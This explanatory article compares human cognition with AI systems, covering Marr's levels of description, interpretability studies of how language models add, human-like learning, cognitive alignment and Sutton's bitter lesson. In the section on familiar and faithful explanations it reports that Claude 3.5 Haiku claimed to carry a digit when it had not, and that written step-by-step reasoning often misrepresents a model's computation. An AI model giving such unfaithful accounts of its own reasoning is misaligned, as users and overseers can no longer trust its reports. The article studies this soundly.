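# Should AI systems be built to match human cognition? What cognitive science offers to AI alignment and evaluation

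## What it means for an AI system to match human cognition

Cognitive science combines psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and computer science to study the mind: how people perceive, learn, remember, reason, use language and make decisions. A cognitive framework is a theory or model of one of these abilities, such as an account of how attention selects what a person notices in a crowded room.

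AI researchers run into cognitive science when they ask whether a system that answers a question correctly has understood it, whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, how a machine could work out what people want from what they choose, and how relying on a machine affects people's judgement. The design question behind these is whether AI systems should match human cognition at all. Much of the disagreement arises because "match" has several meanings.

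The debate now mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, made of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of material to suit it to a particular use. In learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as people intend and in keeping with their values, a definition that doesn't require the system to think like a person.

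### Three levels of description

Researchers usually distinguish the meanings of "match" using the three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). Marr held that nobody fully understands an information-processing device without describing it at all three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived the reason from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to turn inputs into an output. The implementation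 level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells.

At the computational level, 47 + 38 is 85, whether written in Arabic or Roman numerals. A lookup table can find this answer by storing the sums of all ten thousand pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and retrieving the right one. A carrying procedure adds 7 and 8 to make 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to make 8. A schoolchild may follow the same steps. Marr pointed out that a child and a cash register can use the same algorithm even though they are completely different physical objects. The same chip can also run different algorithms, such as a lookup table and a carrying program.

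All three produce 85, so the correct answer doesn't show which method was used. Mistakes are more informative. A child who forgets to carry writes 75, and will also write 76 for 47 + 39 but get 42 + 36 right, because that sum has nothing to carry. A table with one corrupted entry could return any number for 47 + 38 and would still get the neighboring sums right. Marr wrote that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. He had applied this principle to his own work with Tomaso Poggio. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use their first algorithm for combining the two eyes' views, so they replaced it but kept their theory of what the brain computes.

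Pupils' arithmetic does show such signatures. *Repair Theory* (Brown and Van Lehn, 1980) drew on diagnostic programs that had analysed thousands of students' work and produced an extensive catalogue of "bugs" in column subtraction. Each bug is a precisely defined fault in a procedure that the pupil otherwise follows correctly.

Response times are a second source of evidence. A lookup table takes the same time to answer 42 + 36 and 47 + 38, whereas a carrying procedure needs an extra step for the second sum. People behave like the carrying procedure. They usually answer more slowly and make more errors when a sum needs a carry. *Inversion effects in English and Polish*, a study of number words and arithmetic, describes this "carry effect" as robust. Fürst and Hitch (2000) had people add numbers while doing a second, attention-demanding task. Performance on the second task worsened as the number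 of carries rose, and the extra time that carrying takes did not fully explain the decline.

Everybody agrees on what an adding device should compute, but there is no such agreement about language. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), who brought Marr's scheme to machine learning, note that some theorists think the goal of language is to structure thought, while others think it is to communicate. Researchers who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether a machine has reached it.

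### Six kinds of match

The addition example separates six things that a claim of human likeness might mean.

| What matches | What it would mean for 47 + 38 | What evidence would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Person and system both answer 85 | Answers to many sums |
| Errors | Both answer 75, and both get 42 + 36 right | The pattern of mistakes across many sums |
| Processes | Both add the units, carry, then add the tens | Errors and response times, or direct interference with the internal workings |
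| Internal representations | Both hold 47 as four tens and seven units | Judgements of which numbers are alike, or recordings of internal activity |
| Course of learning | Both count before they add, and go through a stage of forgetting to carry | Repeated tests during childhood and during training |
| Brain mechanism | The system's parts work as the brain's do during a carry | Brain imaging set beside the system's internal activity |

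An AI system is an output match for people when it gives the same answers or makes the same choices as they do, and a process match when it reaches them by similar steps. Representational alignment is the degree to which the similarities between an AI system's internal representations agree with the similarities people perceive. For example, a system that represents crimson as close to scarlet and far from green agrees with human vision about those colors.

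Brain mechanism covers more than the other rows. In the narrowest sense, it refers to brain tissue. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains during addition for *Categorical and continuous* and traced two aspects of the carry effect to two distinct parts of a network in the frontal and parietal lobes. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, argues that Marr's implementation level lumps together three things: a system's causal structure, an organism's bodily functions, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. Anyone who thinks the body matters to thought will want to keep these separate. The level's upper boundary is also unclear for neural networks. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a network's procedure is hard to separate from the connections that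 carry it out.

### How a system can match on one and differ on another

Researchers have looked inside two language models to see how they add numbers. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but the findings show that a model can match human cognition in one way while differing greatly from it in another.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model uses parallel paths, one estimating the total and another computing the last digit exactly, and then combines the results. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. Its answer and explanation matched a person's, but its process did not. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.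 The company also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that its tools may introduce artefacts.

This kind of mechanism complicates the rule that errors reveal the process. If the rough estimate for 47 + 38 is too low but the last digit is right, the answer could be 75, the same as that of a child who forgets to carry. But the estimate could also be too high, giving 95, or be wrong on 42 + 36, where the child makes no mistake. A single shared error is therefore weak evidence of a shared process, and an investigator needs to compare the pattern of errors across many sums.

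The second model is Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released with its internal connections open to inspection. It represents numbers as positions on a set of circles, according to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems. Each circle records the remainder after division by some number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add 47 and 38, the model adds their positions on each circle. On the circle of ten, 47 is at 7 and 38 is at 8, and their sum wraps around to 5. On the circle of five, they are at 2 and 3, and their sum wraps around to 0. The model works out all the circles at once, without carrying digits from one column to the next, and 85 is the number that fits them all.

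*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that account, examines how a language model answers calendar questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle internally, much as a person might picture the year. The model has this human-like representation but finds the answer by addition instead of moving round the circle. It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. To test this, the researchers copied the internal activity produced by "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction, from the question about August into a plain sum, raised the probability of 14.

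The model's errors fit that account. It answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. A person counting forward through the calendar has little reason to make mistakes there. Interventions showed that the model had reached the correct sum in 63% of the month questions it got wrong, so it often failed when converting the sum back into a month. The account is incomplete, however, because the researchers had to amplify the circles to about ten times their natural strength to steer the model's answers reliably.

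Representational alignment does not establish that an AI system and humans use the same process. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Andrew Lampinen cautions that methods that look for the strongest signals inside a network can mislead, because those signals need not be the ones that matter most to its computation.

Response times are less informative about language models than about people, because a standard model runs every token through the same stack of layers however hard the problem is. Errors are still informative. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so the gap probably exists because "30" appears more often in written text, which the model was originally trained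 to predict.

In other cases, machines make errors similar to those people make. Models that process both images and words easily find a target with one distinctive feature, but they become less accurate at finding a target defined by a combination of features as crowding increases. They also attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, as people do when they get only a brief glimpse. Ku and colleagues infer that models and people both process several items at once and suffer similar interference.

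An AI system can also match human representations after learning in a very different way. GPT-3 rated musical notes an octave apart as more similar than some notes closer in pitch, as human listeners do, but it learned this pattern from text alone.

Fine-tuning can change a model's outputs without changing all of the underlying processing. GPT-4 replied cautiously when asked directly whether women are bad at management, and advised against stereotyping. But when researchers asked it to pair words with the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben. The pairing task is also a test of behaviour, so it gives only indirect evidence about the model's internal state. It shows that a model can agree with people's considered answers on one kind of question without agreeing on another.

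### A common origin

AI and cognitive science began together in the 1950s and at first shared a standard of success. At a 1956 symposium, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky spoke on grammar, and George Miller spoke on short-term memory. Newell and Simon later looked for a process match between another program, the General Problem Solver, and students by comparing the program's steps with transcripts of the students thinking aloud over the same problems.

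AI and cognitive science drew apart as AI researchers came to judge programs by results. Marr complained that AI researchers had for too long treated a program that performed a task as a theory of that task. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Developers built large language models with a similar indifference to human methods, by taking general-purpose networks and increasing their size and training data. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their review of the two fields, *Bridging Minds and Machines*, that AI has largely pursued task performance.

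AI and the study of the mind continued to exchange ideas. Neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early learning network in the late 1950s, and psychologists helped revive the approach in the 1980s as an account of human memory and language. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties, has roots in the study of animal learning. Mao and colleagues compare it to the training of Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell. Reinforcement learning later informed neuroscience in turn, when neuroscientists noticed in the 1990s that certain dopamine cells in the brain fire much like the error signal in a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

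Researchers disagree about which of the six matches, if any, designers should pursue. Some want AI systems that learn and reason as people do, because people learn a great deal from few examples and can more easily follow reasoning that resembles their own. Others argue that copying human methods would waste machines' different strengths. Still others hold that thinking depends on a body that senses and acts, which a system trained only on text lacks. Researchers who study culture object that "human cognition" is not a single target, since people in different societies reason and judge differently, and that AI must fit many societies. Lampinen and others value cognitive science chiefly for its methods of testing and understanding AI systems. Google DeepMind has proposed a cognitive framework for this purpose. Mao and colleagues propose co-evaluation, in which researchers would assess people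 and AI systems together, including how each changes the other's judgement.

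## The case for AI that learns and reasons as people do

Researchers argue for human-like AI on two grounds, ability and trust. Cognitive scientists who study how children learn think machines need certain human abilities to learn quickly and handle unfamiliar situations. A group of philosophers and computer scientists argues that some people will let a machine make a serious decision only if they recognise its reasons. A system could meet one of these demands without meeting the other. It might master a new game in minutes using a method no player would recognise, or it might apply a doctor's own rules for allocating kidneys but be unable to learn anything else.

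### Five abilities behind fast learning

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) is the classic statement of the argument from ability. Lake and colleagues distinguish pattern recognition, which means finding features that predict a label or a score, from model building, which means working out how the world produces what the learner sees. A learner with such a model can explain events, imagine how they might have gone otherwise, and plan for new goals. Lake and colleagues thought the neural networks of the time were mostly recognising patterns.

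Their running example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained a network on it by reinforcement learning for the equivalent of 924 hours of play, and compared it with a professional gamer who practised for about two hours. The network's score was less than a tenth of the gamer's. Improved versions came much closer, with one reaching 96% of the gamer's score, but they too learned slowly, and one was still playing almost at random after two hours. In an informal experiment, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched or beat the gamer within 20 minutes of practice.

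People can also change their goals. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately start playing for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them, whereas the network would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues attribute this speed and flexibility to five abilities.

Intuitive physics is an everyday grasp of how objects behave. By two months of age, infants expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Adults can look at a tower of blocks and judge whether it will fall, and what would happen if someone jostled the table, glued two blocks together or replaced the wood with lead. Lake and colleagues favour the hypothesis that people run a rough mental simulation, much like the physics software in a video game. PhysNet, a network from Facebook's researchers, matched people at judging from photographs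 whether block towers would fall, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement for towers of two to four cubes.

Intuitive psychology is the ability to see others as having goals and beliefs. When one figure moves towards a box and another blocks its way, viewers take this as hindering. If the box holds something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, the same movements look like protection, and if the first figure knows and wants it anyway, they look paternalistic. Because the movements are identical in all three cases, a rule based only on movements can't distinguish them. In the video game Frostbite, a novice who sees an expert steering away from the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without dying first.

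Causal models represent how things come about. A person who sees an unfamiliar handwritten letter infers the pen strokes that made it. Lake, Tenenbaum and a colleague built a program that represents each letter as a short procedure for drawing it. After seeing one example of a letter, the program recognised further instances as well as people did and could draw new ones.

Compositionality is the building of new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who sees a new kind of two-wheeled vehicle can describe it as two wheels joined by a platform, with handlebars on a post that rises from the platform. After seeing it once, they can recognize others of its kind or sketch a variant. The parts are familiar because the person already knows scooters, unicycles and cars. This is an example of learning to learn, in which earlier learning makes new things quicker to learn.

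A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite with years of experience, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, they argued, so a machine meant to learn like a person must also bring prior knowledge to new tasks. They took no position on whether the five abilities are innate or learned, or whether engineers must build them in.

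This leaves two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that flexible intelligence requires these abilities, however a system acquires them, and the other is that training general-purpose networks on more data won't produce them. Lake and colleagues were tentative about the second, writing that it was unclear whether networks trained purely to predict would ever form complete representations of agents and goals. Large language models begin as networks trained to predict, so their success bears directly on that question.

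### The argument since large language models

Some of the evidence since then has weakened the doubt about general-purpose networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a form of compositionality across a wide range of models. Their internal activity approximates what researchers call a tensor product representation, which stores a structured idea by combining each item with the role it plays and adding up the results:

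"dog bites man" = dog ⊗ biter + man ⊗ bitten

"man bites dog" = man ⊗ biter + dog ⊗ bitten

Each word here stands for a list of numbers, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The two sentences use the same words but produce different totals, so the network can distinguish them. Nobody designed this structure into the networks. Because the structure is only approximate, the paper rejects both the view that successful networks simply carry out a symbolic program and the view that theories of thought can do without symbols.

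Lake has moved some way in this direction. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), which he co-wrote, reviews work on metalearning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems and so practises learning itself. Without changes to their basic architecture, networks trained this way get better at understanding new combinations of known parts, learning from a few examples and learning without forgetting. On this view, machines still need compositionality and learning to learn, but ordinary networks can acquire more of both than earlier critics expected. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) suggests that machines can also acquire some of what they need from language, which carries abstractions that a culture has built up over generations. A powerful enough learner exposed to language can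 recover many of the concepts and causal relations that support human thought.

Tenenbaum (2026), in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, proposes a different approach, which is to build intelligent machines from models of how minds work before language. He points out that young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he said that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart", whereas people are intelligent about simple things from the beginning and build on that.

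What he and others now emphasise is how fast a system can work out an unfamiliar situation. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, a group that includes Tenenbaum and Gershman, describe this with a hierarchy of models. The lowest, Ω₁, is a model of the situation at hand, such as one particular game. Above it stands more general knowledge, Ω₂, such as how games usually work. After observing some evidence *e*, the learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

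P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × …

Suppose a player's character touches a mushroom and grows. Perhaps mushrooms make characters grow, or perhaps characters grow ten seconds into the game. Both hypotheses predict what the player saw, so P(e | Ω₁) is the same for each and the evidence alone can't distinguish them. The middle term can, because anyone who has played a few games knows that picking things up usually has effects, and so settles on the mushroom after a single observation. Ying and colleagues complain that researchers mostly test the models AI systems have already absorbed from huge datasets, and propose games with hidden, unfamiliar rules to show how efficiently a system builds a new model. Their complaint dates from July 2025 and concerns how researchers test AI, so it doesn't establish that the systems of late 2026 would do badly on such games.

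In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland compared people and language models learning from the same new material. People generalised well from it, while models fine-tuned on it largely failed to and relied more on prior expectations. The same models can do much better when the material is in the prompt, which suggests that the weakness is more in making new knowledge a lasting part of the system than in reasoning about it.

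*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Gershman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning. For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², which is 1 when a model's average answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best scores were 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave scores above 0.9 in all three. To check the human data, the researchers reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones more closely than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.84 against 0.62).

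Two of the findings favour Lake and colleagues. The models' agreement with people rose much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding, and Gemini agreed with people least on physical reasoning, which is on the 2016 list. But among models with published weights, larger ones agreed with people more in every medium, and newer ones had no consistent advantage once the researchers allowed for size. Much of the gain in agreement therefore seems to come from scale. CogGym also measures how closely a system's outputs match people's, and a system can differ from people without being less able. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 0.73, but with so few experiments the difference could be due to chance.

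The five abilities are still a good account of what fast, flexible learning involves, but the claim that general-purpose networks can't acquire them has become harder to defend. Researchers still disagree about how much data networks need for this, and about how well what they learn carries over to physical scenes and to situations nobody has written about.

### Reasons a person would recognise

Lake also hopes that studying human and machine intelligence together will make AI more useful to people. He calls this a "personal bet" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Brenden Lake Zeroes In Where Machine and Human Intelligence Meet*, and says that some of the risks come from systems "not really understanding how to help somebody". This concern is related to the argument from trust, which would hold even if machines needed no human abilities to perform well.

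In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask the reader to imagine being a physician whose hospital requires them to let an AI system decide which dying patient gets a kidney. One available system decides as the physician would when calm and rested. The other makes similar decisions by a mechanism that the physician understands but finds foreign. If the two are about equally accurate, Keswani and colleagues expect many people to want the system that decides as they would.

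Keswani and colleagues call an AI system cognitively aligned if it reasons as its user would, given enough time and information, and reports that reasoning truthfully. The resemblance can be fairly coarse. Users seem to care about which facts the system weighs and which values or rules it applies, so it need not copy the brain, or even a person's general habits of thought. Keswani and colleagues say that such a system may be the only kind some people, organisations or governments will trust to act for them unsupervised when the stakes are high, though they don't say it is always the best choice.

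How an AI system reasons matters even if its decisions have matched a person's so far, partly because they may not match in future cases. Two systems might each have agreed with a physician in 95 of 100 past cases and still fail on different future ones, just as a child who forgets to carry and an addition table with a corrupted entry get different sums wrong. Clinicians report wanting to know a system's rationale so that they can predict where it will fail. Keswani and colleagues add that people tend to interpret others' thinking by comparison with their own, so unfamiliar reasoning takes more effort to follow. They acknowledge, however, that nobody has directly tested whether human-like reasoning makes an AI's explanations easier to understand. Someone who delegates a moral choice may also want the system to reach the right result for what they regard as the right reasons.

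There is some evidence that people trust an AI system more when its reasoning resembles their own. Chanda and colleagues (2024), cited by Keswani and colleagues, found that dermatologists trusted a melanoma-detecting system more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. This trust also carries a risk, because a dermatologist who trusts a system for reasoning as she does will also trust it when both make the same mistake.

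An AI system need not resemble its user in every respect. Borders and colleagues (2025), cited by Keswani and colleagues, found that military medics would delegate to a colleague willing to take somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were often unwilling to delegate to anyone who favoured members of their own group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a cognitively aligned system would need to learn which differences its user will tolerate and which would make the user refuse to delegate to it.

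### Familiar explanations and faithful ones

A model's explanation can sound familiar to people and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it had not, so a user who relied on that explanation to predict the model's mistakes would have looked in the wrong place. Keswani and colleagues cite Barez and colleagues (2025), who found that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out often misrepresents the computation that produces the answer. Keswani and colleagues see a similar weakness in constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles during training. The model may cite a principle in its explanation, but nobody can reliably verify that the principle caused the decision.

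An explanation can also accurately describe how a system decides without matching how people reason. Some researchers who build allocation tools fit a simple formula to people's choices, giving each patient points and adding them up. Anyone can inspect the formula, and it does produce the decision. Yet when Keswani and some of the same colleagues interviewed people about allocating kidneys, many described using rules with cut-offs. A physician might, for example, first exclude anyone unlikely to survive the operation and then pick whoever has waited longest. A points formula might agree with her on most pairs of patients but still choose someone with almost no chance of survival because his many years of waiting outweighed that risk.

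Both failures matter for someone who delegates. The unfaithful explanation misleads the physician about what the system will do next. The points formula lets her predict this correctly, but she may find that she has delegated to a judgement she would never have endorsed.

### What the survey found

Keswani and colleagues found no earlier study that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think as they do, so they ran a small one. They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately explain how it reached its output. Machine-Reasoning AI can, but its reasoning may feel foreign to human ways of thinking. Human-Reasoning AI can too, and its reasoning mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the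 problem.

When told to assume that all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. The researchers then asked about 16 specific uses. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advising on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical treatment, deciding who is eligible for bail and choosing whom a missile should target. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, comparing investment risks and flagging credit-card fraud.

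The 86.6% figure is the weaker result. Participants only had to say whether they could imagine any such scenario, and many of the scenarios they described concern something else. One participant wrote, "I always would want an explanation that I can understand", but a clear account of machine reasoning might meet that need. The wording of the descriptions isn't neutral either, since most people would prefer "thoughtful, informed" to "foreign".

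A later task better separates the wish for human-like reasoning from the wish for a system that is easy to understand. Participants ranked six systems for kidney allocation and for life-or-death decisions by a self-driving car. Among the systems that were easy to understand, they ranked a human-reasoning one they could not modify above a machine-reasoning one they could. They therefore seemed to value resemblance to human reasoning for more than its clarity. Here too, the wording helped the human-reasoning system. It described the machine's process as very different from the one participants "would want to use", so their preference is not surprising.

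Participants also rated how much five qualities would affect their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, in low-stakes and high-stakes settings. All five ratings were higher when the stakes were high. The rating for a clear explanation rose by 0.80 points, and the rating for deciding as the participant would rose by 0.37, the smallest increase of the five.

Stated preferences about imaginary systems don't settle the practical questions. Participants gave up nothing by choosing, so the survey can't show how much accuracy they would sacrifice for familiar reasoning, or whether they would sacrifice any. Few of them allocate kidneys or select military targets for a living, and none had worked with a system and seen it fail. They could also assume that each system described itself accurately, whereas real users have no such assurance and might well prefer a system that merely sounds human. Keswani and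 colleagues present the survey as a proof of concept and call for studies of other populations and people with relevant expertise.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that AI should be judged by its performance. Keswani and colleagues quote Korteling and colleagues (2021), who say that trust in AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance". Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but reply that people want AI to think as they do in some important settings, and that the field should be able to provide it. Their reply is about what people want, whereas the objection is about what trust should be based on. For example, a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has little reason to care whether the doctor liked how the software reasons.

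The case for AI that reasons as people do is stronger where there is no independent standard of performance. No test can show who should have received a kidney in the way that a biopsy can show whether a mole was malignant. In the ranking task, Keswani and colleagues had to define accuracy as agreement with what the participant would have decided given enough time and information. If a system is meant to stand in for someone's judgement, its specification has to include how that person judges.

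Another objection is that human-like reasoning must cost accuracy. Keswani and colleagues say there is no principled reason why it must, and cite an early effort, mostly by the same team, in which accuracy did not always fall. The claim is too strong as it stands. Let A be all the models a developer could choose from, and H the smaller set that reason in ways a person would recognise. Since every model in H is also in A,

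lowest error in A ≤ lowest error in H

Restricting the choice to H can help when data is limited, because a narrower choice makes fitting chance patterns less likely. With unlimited data, the restriction can never improve the best result and may worsen it. How much worse the result gets depends on the task. If the aim is to reproduce one physician's considered judgement, and H contains the procedure she uses, the restriction may do no harm. But the best method for detecting cancer or fraud may be one that no person uses. The participants who preferred machine reasoning for flagging fraud seem to have thought so too.

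The third objection is that fitting a model to a single person would take more data than anyone will provide. Keswani and colleagues propose to start with narrow uses, where a decision involves few factors, and to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. If a physician says she excludes patients below a certain chance of survival, for example, the developer learns something that might otherwise take dozens of comparisons to infer. But people don't always know how they decide. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that users may misreport their reasoning, may not know at first how they want to decide, and may change over time. They also note that models which capture people's reasoning in one domain often fail in another, so work on kidney allocation may not help much with bail decisions. They hope that general principles will emerge from enough narrow cases, but this has yet to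 be shown.

### Whose reasoning, and on what kind of day

Human reasoning is also biased, and a faithful copy would reproduce the bias. Keswani and colleagues avoid this by aiming for a system that reasons as the user would with enough time and information, which excludes decisions made when tired or rushed. More than half of the survey's participants rated it essential or very desirable for a system making the car or kidney decisions to correct for their own systematic errors.

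However, nobody can observe the improved version. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values a variety of educational backgrounds but strongly favours graduates of elite universities in her choices. A system trained on her choices alone would learn that preference. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. This is sensible and might teach her something about herself, but it works only if she answers honestly. She may also decide on reflection that elite degrees deserve the extra weight, and the bias would then remain, because reflection removes only the biases a person rejects.

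Correction can also weaken the manager's trust, which was supposed to come from recognising the system's reasoning as her own. The further the system departs from how she actually chooses, the less of that reasoning she will recognise. To decide how much to correct, a developer must judge which of her habits are mistakes and which are values. The developer can't tell from her choices alone, because a mistake and a value can produce the same choice.

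The job applicants also have a stake in this. Keswani and colleagues say that many users would find it unacceptable for a system to reason from gender or ethnicity in ways that reinforce inequality, even if doing so made its predictions more accurate. If a user doesn't object to such reasoning, cognitive alignment doesn't protect the applicants, because its standard is what the user would endorse. The paper leaves that protection to the law and to ethical limits on where such systems may be used.

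## The case for AI that works differently from people

A system that stands in for one physician's judgement has to reproduce how she judges, but most systems can use any method that works. A chess program has to win, and a cancer detector has to find cancers. Some researchers go further and argue that human methods are a poor guide for designers. They point to the history of AI, in which programs built on human expertise kept losing to programs that relied on computation, and to the limits of human minds, which machines mostly don't share. They also argue that people gain more from a machine whose mistakes and strengths differ from their own.

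### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton notes that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually work as if they will only ever have today's computers, which makes building in more human knowledge of the task seem the obvious way to improve a program. This helps at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it do better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

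Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four cases. Many chess researchers had tried to build in a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won by deep search. They complained that people didn't play that way. About twenty years later, the Go programs that won combined search with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Early vision programs looked for features that researchers had chosen, such as edges and cylinders, and neural networks that learn from images now do far better.

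Sutton's argument depends on the claim that built-in knowledge limits how much a program gains from more computing power. Suppose a program with built-in knowledge needs only a hundredth of the computation that a general method needs to perform equally well. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the general method will reach that program's present standard in about ten years. But the program can run on the new computers too, so it would keep its lead unless its built-in knowledge held it back. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but he says that in practice time spent on one is time lost to the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. His four well-chosen cases support this generalisation about how research goes, but do not prove it.

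The winning vision networks also had convolution built in, as Sutton himself mentions. Convolution applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately to recognise a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an influential early network of this kind on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Neural networks themselves began with ideas about nerve cells, and reinforcement learning began with ideas about animal training. The methods that overtook human expertise in Sutton's cases therefore took a lot from the study of minds and brains about how to learn and how to arrange a system's parts, but they used very little of what people know about chess or speech.

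Sutton can accept most of this. He opposes building in the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, because he thinks their complexity is endless. "Building in how we think we think does not work in the long run," he writes. He would therefore object if engineers built in intuitive physics or intuitive psychology, an option that Lake and colleagues left open. Sutton would build in only the methods for discovering such things. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from August 2026, he called animal learning a source of inspiration but not a constraint. He does want machines that learn throughout their lives, as animals do.

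### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton is less sure that his essay justifies building ever larger language models, though many people cite it for that purpose. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that these models clearly use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of human knowledge helping for a while before other methods surpass it. He told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed enormous scaling, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger.

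AI companies have responded to the shortage of human text by training models on synthetic data, which other programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake". Javed, his former student and co-founder, argued that somebody still has to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. The published evidence is mixed. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …* cites Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output degrade, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that this doesn't happen when the synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it.

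The best reply to the bitter lesson starts from the same dependence on human text. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that Sutton's essay concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not the knowledge in its training data. A Go program can generate as many equally informative games as it needs, but people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. On this view, scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* adds that imitating people saves a huge amount of computation, because a system that didn't would have to rediscover what evolution and culture have already produced.

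These replies refute the idea that computation alone is enough. They offer less support for designing AI around a theory of the mind, because developers could train models on human writing without knowing how the writers thought. Sutton also limits his own claim, telling Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

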